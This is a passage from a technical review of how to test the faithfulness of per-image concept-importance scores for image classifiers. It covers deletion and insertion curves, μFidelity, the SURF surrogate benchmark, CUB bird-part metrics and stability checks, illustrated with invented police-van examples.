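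The second experiment tested the scores on 500 validation images. The researchers masked or revealed concepts in order of their relevance to each image and recorded the network's accuracy against the share of hidden pixels. HU-MCD did better than ACE in both tests, and when concepts were revealed, ACE's results were close to those of a random order. HU-MCD's advantage over MCD was smaller, and at some points the two were about equal. The paper shows these results only as curves.

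The comparison with ACE favours HU-MCD because ACE ordered concepts by its class-wide TCAV scores, while HU-MCD could use a different order for each photograph. The comparison with MCD is fairer, since MCD also has image-specific scores. The averages cover only concepts present in at least 75% of the images, so the experiment gives little information about rare concepts, which are the most likely to make a photograph an exception to its class. HU-MCD's scores also require a layer followed only by linear steps.

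## Testing scores by deleting and inserting concepts

Grobrügge and colleagues compared HU-MCD with competing methods by hiding and revealing concepts in order of their claimed importance. Six of the eight published faithfulness measures that Kumar and Ahuja list in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* are tests of this kind. Researchers usually average the results over many images, but an analyst can also run such a test on a single image.

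### One photograph, step by step

The *deletion test* has four steps.

1. Rank the concepts by their scores for this photograph.
2. Record the class logit with every concept in place.
3. Delete the top-ranked concept and record the logit again. Then delete the next one as well, and continue until none is left.
4. Plot the logit against the number of deleted concepts and calculate the area under the curve, taken here as the average of the logits recorded after each deletion.

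If the ranking is right, the logit falls early and the area is small. The *insertion test* starts with every concept deleted and adds them back from the top of the ranking, so a good ranking gives a large area. (The main text of *A Holistic Approach* describes insertion in increasing order of importance, but in their proofs Fel and colleagues add the most important concept first, which is the usual version.)

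In photograph B of the four invented police vans, the lettering is out of sight. The wheel contributes 4 to the logit, asphalt 1 and lettering 0. Deleting them in that order takes the logit from 5 to 1, then 0, then 0, an area of 0.33. The reversed order gives 5, 4 and 0, an area of 3. A random ranking has an average area of 1.67, the mean over the six possible orders.

One random order is a poor comparison because it may be good or bad by luck. Ten concepts can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways but leave only 1,024 possible sets of remaining concepts, so an analyst can compute the logit for every set and use the results to calculate the best, worst and average areas exactly.

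Deleting a concept that counts against the class raises the logit, so if a correct ranking ends with negative scores, the deletion curve falls and then rises. *Contrastive Concept Importance* reports such turning points for the margin between two classes, at the step where the deletions move from concepts that favour one class to concepts that favour the other.

### A test of the scores' sizes

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the concepts. The third test that Fel and colleagues adapt, *μFidelity*, also uses the sizes of the scores. The analyst draws many random sets $S$ of $m$ concepts, deletes each set from the photograph, and computes the correlation

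$$\mu F = \operatorname{corr}_{|S|=m}\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\varphi_i,\;\; F(u) - F(u_{-S})\Big)$$

Here $\varphi_i$ is the score of concept $i$, $F(u)$ is the logit as a function of the concept coordinates $u$, and $u_{-S}$ is $u$ with the coordinates in $S$ set to zero. The result is 1 if the fall in the logit increases in exact proportion to the total score of the concepts in $S$.

For photograph B, deleting wheel and lettering lowers the logit by 4, wheel and asphalt by 5, and lettering and asphalt by 1. The concepts' contributions in this photograph add up to the same three numbers, so the correlation between these sums and the actual falls is 1. The average contributions for the class (2 for the wheel, 4.5 for lettering and 0.5 for asphalt) add up to 6.5, 2.5 and 5 for the same pairs, and the correlation between these sums and the actual falls is −0.38.

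μFidelity is a correlation, so doubling every score doesn't change it. It can confirm that concept A's contribution exceeds concept C's by twice as much as concept B's does, but not that the wheel contributed 4 rather than 8.

### Where to delete a concept

An analyst can delete a concept from the photograph's pixels, from the network's activations (directly or through the concept coordinates), or from the network's weights. The table draws mainly on Kumar and Ahuja's survey. CDISCO finds concept vectors with singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA.

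| Method | Place of deletion | Replacement | Output recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Pixels | Grey | Accuracy |
| MCD | Pixels | Inpainting | Accuracy |
| HU-MCD | Pixels | Masking inside the network | Accuracy |
| CDISCO, first test | Pixels | Grey | Number of classes that lose over 80% of their accuracy |
| CDISCO, second test | Weights | Zero | Accuracy |
| CRAFT | Concept coordinates | Zero | Class logit |
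| *Contrastive Concept Importance* | Concept coordinates, and activations | Zero, and projection | Margin between two classes |

Deleting pixels from the image tests the whole classifier, so it can expose a concept map that marks the wrong part of the photograph. But it removes everything in the region, including properties that belong to other concepts. Setting a concept coordinate to zero is more precise, but the test then starts from the rebuilt activation and ignores the residual. Projecting the concept vector out of the original activation keeps the residual, but also removes whatever the concept shares with overlapping concepts.

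Deleting a concept from the weights alters the classifier for every image, which suits questions about a class better than questions about one photograph. If the last step is linear and the analyst projects the concept vector out of the class weights, the logit is the same as after projecting it out of the activation:

$$\big(w_k - (w_k\cdot\hat v)\hat v\big)\cdot a = w_k\cdot\big(a - (a\cdot\hat v)\hat v\big)$$

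Testing concepts by changing pixels requires a region of the image for each concept. Vielhaben and colleagues assign every position in the image to the concept most strongly present there, score each region by the relevance it contains, and delete the regions in the order of their scores for that image. They plot accuracy against the share of pixels deleted, because a method whose concepts cover large regions would otherwise have an advantage.

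Their results show why steep curves can mislead. For PCA and the version of MCD with perpendicular concepts, accuracy fell after the first deletion and then stayed flat, because one concept contained nearly everything relevant. Among the other methods, MCD lost accuracy fastest, ahead of its K-means version and ACE. The researchers point out that a single concept covering the whole object would give the steepest curve but would be no more informative than a heatmap. Deletion curves are therefore safest for comparing different orderings of the same concepts. If the concepts also differ, a steeper curve may only mean that one method's concepts are broader.

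### Scores that cannot fail

Only a linear step remains after the penultimate layer, so the logit is a sum of concept contributions and a bias, $b_k + \sum_i u_i c_i$, where $c_i$ is the class weight of concept $i$. Deleting the coordinate of concept $i$ at this layer lowers the logit by $u_i c_i$, regardless of which other concepts have already been deleted. Deleting the largest contributions first therefore gives the lowest possible logit after every step, and inserting them first gives the highest. The correlation in μFidelity is 1 because the contributions of any set of concepts add up to the drop in the logit when that set is deleted.

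Fel and colleagues state this as two theorems. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE are all optimal on all three metrics at this layer. Their proof for deletion and insertion uses matroids, which are combinatorial structures for which picking the best remaining item at each step is optimal. For a plain sum, though, the argument amounts to sorting. RISE is optimal even though it gets the sizes of the concepts' contributions wrong.

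The tests can still detect bad scores. SmoothGrad returns only the class weights, so it ranks lettering first in photograph B, where there is no lettering. Its area is 2, worse than the random average of 1.67. CRAFT's Sobol index squares the contributions. In B this preserves the order and gives a correlation of 0.98, but in a photograph with a strongly negative concept it would rank that concept near the top.

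A perfect result, however, shows little more than that the code is correct. Occlusion measures how much the logit falls when one concept is removed, and the deletion test checks whether it falls when concepts are removed. The proof makes no assumption about the concept vectors, so random vectors would pass as easily as vectors for stripes and wheels. The residual doesn't affect the result either. If the rebuilt activation gives a logit of 5 and the original gives 10, the test checks only how the scores divide the 5. A report of the test should therefore include the logit of the original activation beside the start of the curve.

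We should partly expect the improvement that Fel and colleagues found towards the end of a ResNet-50, because the remaining network becomes simpler and fewer interactions affect the scores. The improvement is therefore weaker evidence that explanations at the last layer describe the whole classifier better.

The guarantee also depends on which output the test measures. In the earlier beagle example, deleting the floppy ears first gives the best curve for the beagle logit, but deleting the coat pattern first closes more of the gap to "English foxhound". The opposite order could therefore do better in a test that measures accuracy.

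### Where the test has something to decide

At earlier layers concepts can interact, so the outcome of the test is not fixed in advance. For example, the network recognises the police van from either its wheels or its lettering. The logit is 8 with both, 7.5 with only the wheels, 7.8 with only the lettering and 2 with neither. If the van also has blue lights, they add 1 to the logit in every case.

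| Score used for the ranking | Order of deletion | Logit after each deletion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal | Lights, lettering, wheels | 8, 7.5, 2 | 5.83 |
| Shapley value | Lettering, wheels, lights | 8.5, 3, 2 | 4.5 |

The Shapley ranking does better overall but worse at the first step. The lights are the best single concept to delete, but the best pair is the wheels and lettering, so no order is best at every step. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, call the missing property *monotonicity*, which requires the best set of each size to be part of the best set one concept larger. It holds when the concepts' effects add up. Without it, the area is a compromise between steps, and the full curve is more informative than that single number.

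The two tests can also give different results for such a photograph. Deleting the lettering hardly changes the logit, but inserting it first raises the logit by 5.8. Møller and colleagues show that deletion and insertion are equivalent if both use the same replacement for missing features, but their deletion formula removes the least important features first, while their text describes the usual order, most important first. In that usual order, the tests are equivalent when feature effects are additive, but not in general, so it is worth running both.

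*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested scores at several layers. Its network computes the output from concepts and divides each logit exactly among them. Deleting concepts in order of these contributions lowered the logit and the accuracy faster than deleting them in order of saliency or Sobol scores, especially at earlier layers. The earlier-layer results are more informative than those at the last layer, where several scores tie by construction. However, the findings apply to a specially built network, not to an ordinary classifier explained after training.

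Deleting a few concepts in an early block made accuracy collapse. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues see this as a sign of faithfulness, but they also traced the collapse to a small set of concepts that contribute to every decision. A ranking that put these concepts first for every photograph could produce a steep curve without identifying anything specific to the photograph. More convincingly, when they repeated the test with those concepts protected from deletion, the paper's contribution scores still beat the other scores.

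A method can also score well because it was trained to do so. Møller and colleagues openly train a network to rank pixels so that the insertion area is as large as possible. A large area then shows that the training worked, but the rankings need other checks to support them. Møller and colleagues report several, including whether the explanation changes when the model's weights are randomised.

### The class ranking as the order to beat

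Most published comparisons use a random order as the baseline, which is too easy to beat. The next table gives the deletion areas for all four police vans, again using the linear logit.

| Order of deletion | A | B | C | D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The photograph's own contributions | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Class ranking: lettering, wheel, asphalt | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
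| Random (average of all orders) | 2.83 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 2.17 | 2.33 |
| The photograph's own order, reversed | 4.67 | 3.00 | 4.67 | 4.17 | 4.13 |

On average, the class ranking does far better than a random order, so a per-image score that repeated the class ranking for every photograph would easily pass the usual test. Only a comparison with the class ranking can show whether a per-image score adds anything.

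The averages also don't show which photographs benefit from the per-image score. In A and C the two orders are the same, so the difference in area is 0 and these photographs can't be used to compare the scores. Almost all of the gain comes from B, where the class ranking does worse than chance and the difference is 1.67. In D the difference is only 0.17. An analyst should report the difference for each photograph and show the distribution. In a class with few exceptions, the mean gain would be tiny even though the per-image score was indispensable for those exceptions.

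At the penultimate layer, exact contributions always do at least as well as the class ranking. Finding that they do better is therefore uninformative, but the size of the difference still measures how much the class ranking misses. To run a test that the per-image score could fail, the analyst has to delete concepts differently from how the score defines deletion, for example by scoring in concept coordinates and deleting in pixels.

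Another useful order to compare against ranks concepts by how strongly each is present. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against reading the magnitude of a concept as its importance to one prediction. In photograph B, wheel and asphalt both have a coordinate of 2, but wheel contributes 4 and asphalt contributes 1.

Published experiments only partly test concept scores for single images. In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues deleted and inserted concept coordinates and found steeper curves for Sobol rankings than for TCAV rankings. Both methods ranked concepts by overall importance to a class, so the result favours one class ranking over another. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the experiment as covering 100,000 ImageNet images for each of five random seeds, with shading around the curves to show the standard deviation over the five runs. Averages over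 so many images would agree closely even if the individual images differed a great deal, so the shading doesn't show how well a ranking fits any one image.

The comparisons of MCD and HU-MCD with ACE tested image-specific rankings against a class-wide one, but the methods also used different concepts, so either difference could explain the gap. A cleaner experiment would rank the same MCD concepts once by their relevance to the image and once by their relevance to the class.

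*Contrastive Concept Importance* comes closest to testing whether the choice of photograph matters, because its test on 202 pairs of classes compared its order of concepts with several others, including the class-wide ranking of the same concepts. But the paper summarises the results over those pairs, so it gives clearer evidence for the effect of the rival class than for the effect of the photograph.

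### Two objections to deletion

Kumar and Ahuja leave deletion tests out of their benchmark because they consider the tests too unreliable. They object first that nobody knows how to delete one concept. Whatever replaces the concept must remove it completely and leave all others alone, and research on pixel explanations has found that common replacements guarantee neither. Averaging over the missing feature's plausible values would be more accurate, but the number of possibilities is very large.

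Zero is not always a valid replacement for a concept coordinate. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026), which studies recordings of signals rather than images, describes each stretch of a recording by concept weights that add up to 1, so setting them all to zero produces a description that no recording could have. The paper repeats its test with two valid replacements, equal weights and the average weights from training. On epilepsy recordings, both of its scoring methods still beat a random order. The lead was small with equal weights, where the areas were 0.751 and 0.763, against 0.788 for random (lower is better).

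The other objection is that deleting a concept may produce an input unlike anything the network processed in training, such as a photograph with a grey hole or an activation with the stripes concept removed. A highly nonlinear network can behave erratically on such inputs, so the logit may fall for reasons unrelated to the concept. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack that exploits this by changing a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs. The explanations then hide the model's reliance on undesirable features, which it still uses on realistic inputs.

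Experiments on other kinds of intervention support the concern about activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of methods often push activations outside the network's natural range. According to the paper, this can be harmless or seriously misleading, depending on how the network responds to the altered activations.

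Deleting a concept can produce an unusual activation, but this is mostly harmless for a logit when the last step is linear, because a weighted sum doesn't behave erratically on unusual inputs. The logit may be unusual, but it won't be arbitrary. The deletion test is therefore least affected by this problem at the penultimate layer, where the best scores pass by construction, and most affected at earlier layers and in pixels, where passing would be informative. The objection about removing one concept alone applies at every layer, because overlapping concept vectors are just as much of a problem in a linear model.

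Rebuilding the activation can also move it away from real activations before the analyst deletes any concepts. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues measured the distance from rebuilt activations to the nearest real one. For a ResNet-50, the distance was 0.29 with NMF or K-means and 0.36 with PCA. This is a reason to prefer NMF to PCA for the test, but the figures are for complete reconstructions, and removing half of the concepts could move the activation much further away.

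### How far the replies go

Inpainting partly addresses the second objection. Vielhaben and colleagues chose it over grey patches to keep their images comparatively realistic, and it seems clearly better for small regions. It works less well as the missing region grows, so they left out the insertion-type test, which starts with most of the image missing. Inpainting helps less with the first objection, because the new content may contain the deleted concept again or introduce another one.

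Masking, as in HU-MCD, avoids that problem because it adds no new content. It reduces the influence of the hole's colour and outline, but the network still has to classify a partial image, and the mask removes every property in the region.

Realistic edits that remove one concept and keep the rest would answer both objections. Kumar and Ahuja accept that staying close to real data helps, but point out that it requires an accurate model of what real inputs look like. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) removed concepts from images of a class and compared the fall in each concept's Visual-TCAV score with the fall in the class probability. Larger falls in one tended to go with larger falls in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.66. This moderate correlation is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the edits removed only the concept,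 because an edit that damaged the image in general could also lower both numbers.

An analyst can also compare two orders of the same concepts, using the same replacement, without needing perfect deletion. Both curves then start and end at the same inputs, and some of the damage from deletion affects both. A difference between the curves is therefore better evidence than the steepness of either one. It isn't decisive, because the curves pass through different partial images, and the model may respond erratically to one of them.

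Kumar and Ahuja's objections rule out treating the area under a deletion curve as a general measure of faithfulness. On their own measure, which involves no deletion, HU-MCD scores better than MCD only when both use few concepts. This limits what HU-MCD's lead in its deletion tests shows. But the objections don't justify abandoning deletion for a single photograph. A claim that the label depends on the wheels is about what would happen without them, and it is hard to test without removing them in some way. It is reasonable to repeat the test with replacements that have different weaknesses, such as inpainting in the pixels and projection in the activation. If the per-image order beats the class ranking for that photograph under both, the result is unlikely to be an artefact of one replacement.

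## Testing scores against the model's full output and against known answers

Deletion tests change the image or its activation, so the network may be responding to the damage. Other tests leave both unchanged and check whether the explanation accounts for the network's output. A photograph's concepts, their coordinates and their importance should be enough to estimate the score the classifier gave each class.

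A *surrogate* is a function that estimates the model's output from an explanation. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja call an explanation completely faithful if a surrogate can use it to reproduce the model's output for every input. Measured faithfulness therefore depends on the choice of surrogate and error measure.

### Rebuilding the activation first

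Zhang and colleagues test ICE by running the rebuilt activation through the rest of the network. They report how often the predicted class stays the same, and the relative error in the correct class's logit. They accept that the explanations will sometimes be wrong. For uses where this matters, they suggest discarding the network's last layers and classifying with the approximate model instead. This reduces accuracy somewhat, but the explanation then exactly describes the classifier in use.

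ConceptSHAP's surrogate rebuilds the activation with a small network. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* points out that this network can take a long time to train.

Kumar and Ahuja object that both surrogates are too complex. A reader can't rebuild 2,048 numbers in their head, so the surrogate performs computation that the explanation was supposed to make unnecessary. Neither surrogate uses the importance scores, so wrong scores can't lower the result. Both tests also measure the error on only one class per image.

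### SURF

Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), starts from the network's last layer. Leaving out the bias, the logit of class $k$ is

$$w_k \cdot a = \lVert w_k \rVert \,(a \cdot \hat w_k)$$

where $\hat w_k$ is the class's weight vector scaled to length one. This has the form of an explanation with a single concept per class. The concept vector is $\hat w_k$, the coordinate is $a \cdot \hat w_k$, and the importance is $\lVert w_k \rVert$. SURF treats every explanation in the same way, by multiplying importance by coordinate and adding up:

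$$\hat y_k = \sum_i \alpha_{ki}\,u_{ki}$$

Here $u_{ki}$ is the coordinate of the $i$-th concept for class $k$, and $\alpha_{ki}$ is its importance. The surrogate has nothing to train.

SURF compares the results with the model's logits $y$ and probabilities $p$ over $N$ images and $C$ classes:

$$\text{logit error} = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_x\sum_k |y_k - \hat y_k|, \qquad \text{probability error} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_x\sum_k |p_k - \hat p_k|$$

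The probability error runs from 0 to 1. If a classifier gives "zebra" 0.8 and "horse" 0.2, and the surrogate gives each 0.5, the error is 0.3. Kumar and Ahuja use both measures because each can miss some errors. With 101 classes, the predicted class makes up less than 1% of the logit error. The probability error depends mostly on the predicted class, so it can be low even when many of the other logits are wrong.

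### Random explanations as a check on the test

Nobody knows how faithful a real explanation is, so Kumar and Ahuja made three explanations whose correct order by faithfulness is known. The first had the exact concepts and importances from the classifier's last layer. The second had the same concepts but random importances between 0 and 1. In the third, both the concept vectors and the importances were random. The classifier was a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 classes. The table gives averages over ten runs, and "same label" is the share of images for which the surrogate and the model predict the same class.

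| Explanation | ConceptSHAP test, same label | ICE test, same label | SURF, same label | SURF, probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 9.0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Random importances | 9.0% | 100% | 97.5% | 0.86 |
| Everything random | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 0.88 |

The ICE test gives 100% even with random importances because it never uses them. It remains a reasonable test of the concepts, but it can't show whether a per-image score is right.

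The ConceptSHAP result is stranger, since the test scores a random explanation higher than an exact one. A trained surrogate can apparently learn to decode random numbers, in which case a high result reflects what the surrogate learned. The 9% for the exact explanation looks more like a training failure, because the number the surrogate receives for each class already determines that class's logit. A version that Kumar and Ahuja trained to minimise logit error stayed at about 6% in all three settings, so the jump to 97.6% depends on how the surrogate is trained.

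SURF ranks the three explanations correctly, but the sizes of its errors need careful interpretation. For the correct class, the relative logit error with random importances was 0.83, so the surrogate's logit was typically only about a sixth of the true one. Such small logits spread the probability almost evenly over the 101 classes. An exactly even spread would produce an error of 0.88 if the model gave its top class a probability of about 0.89. Dividing all the exact importances by six would shrink the logits just as much and probably raise the probability error nearly as far, without changing the order of the concepts in any image. The probability error therefore penalises a wrong scale almost as heavily as a meaningless explanation.

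Agreement on the label has the opposite weakness, as it stayed at 97.5% even with random importances. The right class presumably leads by enough in most images to stay ahead after the rescaling.

### The benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven published methods on the same classifier, with five concepts per class.

| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
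| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the model. Even the sparse autoencoder's explanation puts almost a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes.

The sparse autoencoder also had the lowest errors on two other classifiers, but its lead was less convincing. On VGG11, its probability error was 0.567, against 0.616 for ICE, but it matched the model's label for only 62% of images, against 94% for ICE. For predicting face attributes, MCD had a lower logit error than the sparse autoencoder. On a network that estimates people's ages, the sparse autoencoder's explanation differed from the network's estimate by 3.67 years on average.

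Adding concepts steadily improved only MCD and HU-MCD, and their gains levelled off. CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO barely improved or got worse on at least one of the two errors.

Kumar and Ahuja give two reasons for the poor results. First, most methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, and these concepts describe other images badly. To rebuild the "lobster" logit for a photograph of a piano, the surrogate has to describe the piano with lobster concepts. Second, most methods don't require the concepts to account for the logits. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD can account for the logits, but only by including a residual that readers can't interpret.

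The lobster problem hardly affects an explanation of how much each concept added to the piano logit, because that explanation uses only the piano concepts. It matters more for SURF's logit error, where 100 of the 101 logits belong to other classes, and for explaining why the model chose "piano" over another particular class, which requires both logits. The sparse autoencoder avoids much of the problem because it learns one set of 505 concepts from images of every class. The other methods have the same total number of concepts, but the sparse autoencoder can use all of them for every logit.

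For MCD and HU-MCD, the second reason gives the error a precise meaning. Kumar and Ahuja set the importances to the exact class weights $w_k \cdot v_i$ and the residual's coordinates to zero. Leaving out the bias, the error in each logit is then

$$y_k - \hat y_k = w_k \cdot r$$

which is the contribution of the residual $r$. MCD's error of 0.426 doesn't show that its contributions are wrong. It shows how far they are from the whole output when the chart leaves out the residual.

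### Using TCAV and Sobol scores as weights

CRAFT's error has another source. Its importances are Sobol indices, which measure each concept's share of the output's variance, and Fel and colleagues didn't design them to be multiplied by anything. For the four police vans from earlier, the true weights are 2 for the wheel, 3 for lettering and 0.5 for asphalt. The TCAV scores are all 1, and the average Sobol indices are about 0.29, 0.70 and 0.02. The table uses these scores as weights to rebuild each van's logit, then scales each method's results by one constant so that their average is correct.

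| Photograph | Van logit | Rebuilt from TCAV scores | Rebuilt from Sobol indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.5 | 8 | 8.8 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 3.1 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 8.7 |
| D | 6.5 | 6 | 7.3 |

Without the constant, the Sobol indices would give logits between 0.6 and 1.7, and the SURF error would be huge. Much of CRAFT's error of 0.878 may be of this kind. A random explanation has almost the same error, but CRAFT's surrogate predicted the model's label for 91% of the images, compared with 1% for the random explanation's surrogate.

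Errors remain after the scale is corrected. The Sobol indices give photograph B, where the lettering is hidden, a logit of 3.1. The rival class has 4, so the surrogate would change B's label. Squaring the contributions makes the wheel's weight too small relative to the lettering's. With TCAV scores, B ties with A for the highest logit, and the wheel and asphalt appear to contribute equally to B, although the wheel contributes four times as much.

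ICE's result is harder to interpret because it is unclear which importance score the benchmark used. Zhang and colleagues take the slope from TCAV but average its value instead of counting how often it is positive. At the last layer, this average equals the exact class weight. If the benchmark used it, ICE's error of 0.628 comes entirely from the residual, as with MCD. But Kumar and Ahuja write that they used the TCAV method. If they meant the share of positive slopes, every importance at the last layer would be 0 or 1, because the slope is the same for all images. Some of the error would then come from these all-or-nothing scores.

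Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) offer a useful way to consider whether SURF is unfair to these scores. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, which covers scores for input features rather than concepts, they prove that three common tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that choosing a test also means choosing what the explanation is supposed to claim about the model, and that researchers have to justify this choice by how people will use the explanation.

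SURF tests whether each logit is the sum, over concepts, of importance times coordinate. A TCAV score gives only the share of a class's images for which more of the concept would raise the class logit, so a large SURF error is no evidence against it. Kumar and Ahuja defend their surrogate as the mental calculation a reader would do to connect the explanation with the prediction. This seems right for a tool that shows a photograph's concepts with an importance beside each, because such a display encourages readers to combine the numbers. But multiplying a TCAV or Sobol score by a coordinate doesn't give the concept's contribution. It is also unnecessary at the last layer, where multiplying two vectors gives the concept's exact weight for the class.

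### A correct total with the wrong reasons

SURF compares totals, so it can miss errors in how an explanation divides a total among concepts. For example, an explanation of the police vans might swap the weights of wheel and asphalt, giving wheel 0.5 and asphalt 2. Each list in the table gives the contributions of wheel, lettering and asphalt.

| Photograph | True contributions | With swapped weights | Error in the logit | Order of concepts |
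|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 6, 0.5 | 0.5, 6, 2 | 0 | Wrong |
| B | 4, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 4 | 0 | Wrong |
| C | 2, 6, 0 | 0.5, 6, 0 | 1.5 | Right |
| D | 0, 6, 0.5 | 0, 6, 2 | 1.5 | Right |

The average error of 0.75 correctly shows that the explanation is flawed. But the error is zero in photographs A and B, where the explanation ranks the concepts wrongly, and 1.5 in the other two, where it ranks them correctly. Wheel and asphalt have equal coordinates in A and B, so swapping their weights leaves the sum unchanged.

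An analyst explaining one photograph should still compute the error for that photograph, because Kumar and Ahuja's averages don't provide it. A large error means the listed concepts don't account for the output. A small error means the scores add up to roughly the right total, but the individual scores could still be wrong. Checking them requires a test that separates the concepts, such as deletion.

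SURF also applies only to the last layer, where the logit is a weighted sum. At earlier layers, a linear surrogate would fail even for a correct explanation, and Kumar and Ahuja leave those layers to future work.

An explanation with no error may still be useless to a person. The exact explanation in the randomisation check would be, because it has only one concept per class. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues warn that exact contributions don't make FaCT's concepts interpretable, and they measure the concepts' consistency separately.

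### Birds with labelled parts

Researchers can also compare an explanation with a known answer. Yeh and colleagues made a synthetic dataset to check whether their method recovered the concepts they had put into the data. The BARS and BAM datasets let researchers control which concept a network needs. Ordinary photographs have no record of what a classifier used, though some are labeled with what they show.

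CUB is a collection of about 11,800 photographs of 200 kinds of bird. It has 112 yes-or-no concept labels, such as "white throat", and marks the centres of 12 body parts. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett used CUB to test a *post-hoc concept bottleneck model*. The model is an existing network, here a ResNet-18, with a new last layer that classifies birds from named concepts alone. Each concept has a vector trained on example images. A concept's score in one photograph is its weight for the class times the photograph's coordinate along that vector.

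The *concept existence metric* is the share of the highest-ranked concepts that are present in the photograph according to its labels. The table uses the whole test set to compare three ways of ranking the concepts.

| Ranking | Top concept present | Top five present |
|---|---|---|
| Class weight only | 39.2% | 37.1% |
| Coordinate only | 84.3% | 77.2% |
| Class weight times coordinate | 49.3% | 41.2% |

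In 55.4% of the bird photographs the model classified correctly, the concept with the largest product of weight and coordinate was present. For an American redstart with a black throat, the top concept was "white throat", though "black throat" was also among the top five.

The *concept location metric* checks whether the brightest region of a concept's heatmap contains the centre of the correct body part. For the top concept, the brightest twelfth of the image contained the centre 13.3% of the time, the brightest quarter 33.4%, and the brightest half 59.0%. Regions of the same sizes placed at random would contain it about 8%, 25% and 50% of the time, so the maps did only slightly better than chance. One map for "grey leg" covered a nuthatch's whole body. Since photographers tend to put the bird near the middle, a map that always marked the middle might do as well.

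These results are strong evidence against using the heatmaps to locate a concept. They are weaker evidence about the scores, because a model may rightly fail the existence test.

One reason is that a concept's absence can count as evidence. Coordinates in this model can be negative, so if "white throat" has a negative coordinate in the redstart photograph and a negative weight for "American redstart", the product is positive. The score would then mean that the lack of a white throat counted in favour of the redstart, which makes sense because the bird's throat is black. The published example doesn't show whether this happened. An analyst could check the sign of the coordinate, and a display could list such concepts as "no white throat".

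The test also favours scores that ignore the classifier. Ranking by the coordinate alone does best by far, although the coordinate measures only the concept's presence. Aysel and colleagues therefore base their argument on the product.

Correlation between features is another reason an explanation can name a concept that isn't visible in the image. In one example, the explanation lists hooves as a reason the model recognised a cow whose feet are out of sight. The vector for "hooves" may also detect other features that occur with hoofed animals, such as four legs or the grass they feed on. If the model used those features, the contribution can be correct even though the concept's name is wrong. The wrong name still makes the explanation fail for its reader, but fixing it requires a better vector or a better name rather than a different score.

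A similar problem affects a third metric, which compares class weights with the labels across all 200 kinds of bird. For black eyes, the similarity was −0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1. But so many birds have black eyes that the feature is little help in telling them apart, so a classifier can be accurate without giving it weights that match the labels.

Aysel and colleagues describe their metrics as sanity checks that don't directly measure how useful the concepts are as explanations. A failed check is a good reason to look at the concept's examples, its vector and the sign of its coordinate before trusting its name.

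### Scores that should stay the same

Stability checks need no labels. They compare the explanations before and after a change that shouldn't matter. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) applied them to two systems that report lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc (the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye) in photographs of the retina. One system, MedSAM, outlines structures in medical images, and the other is a general model that answers questions about pictures.

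To find the regions that each concept depends on, they divided each photograph into about seven segments, blacked out 50 different combinations, and trained a surrogate to predict how much the concept's score changed. They then added a date or a hospital logo to the photograph and repeated the analysis. They compared the two explanations with the Jaccard index, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. The table shows the range over four datasets.

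| Concept | MedSAM, date added | MedSAM, logo added | Question-answering model, date added | Question-answering model, logo added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 0.43–0.60 | 0.25–0.51 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Vessels | 0.66–0.72 | 0.25–0.43 | 0.60–1.00 | 0.43–1.00 |
| Optic disc | 0.96–0.98 | 0.45–0.99 | 0.43–0.67 | 0.43–0.67 |

Neither system was stable for all three concepts. MedSAM's explanations of the optic disc barely changed when a date was added, but its explanations of lesions changed a lot. The other system showed the reverse. With so few segments, though, a small change has a large effect on the index. For example, two explanations that each mark two segments and share one have an index of 0.33.

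The researchers also repeated the analysis on unchanged photographs, and the standard deviation of a concept's importance was below 0.02 in every case. An explanation can therefore be almost identical from run to run and still change when someone adds a logo, so repeating the calculation can't replace testing on altered images.

The study used only 40 photographs and no diagnostic classifier. Its results concern how reliably the two systems report whether a concept is present. Mollapour and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't prove that a concept caused a model's output.

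An analyst can easily run the same check on per-image relevance scores, but should also record the classifier's logits. If a logo changes the logits, the classifier responded to it, and a faithful explanation should change too. A large change in the scores is more suspicious when the logits stay the same, although two concepts' contributions can change by equal and opposite amounts and cancel out. Stable scores don't show that a method is faithful, because a method that repeated the class ranking for every photograph would also pass the check.

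## Whether per-image scores help people predict the model

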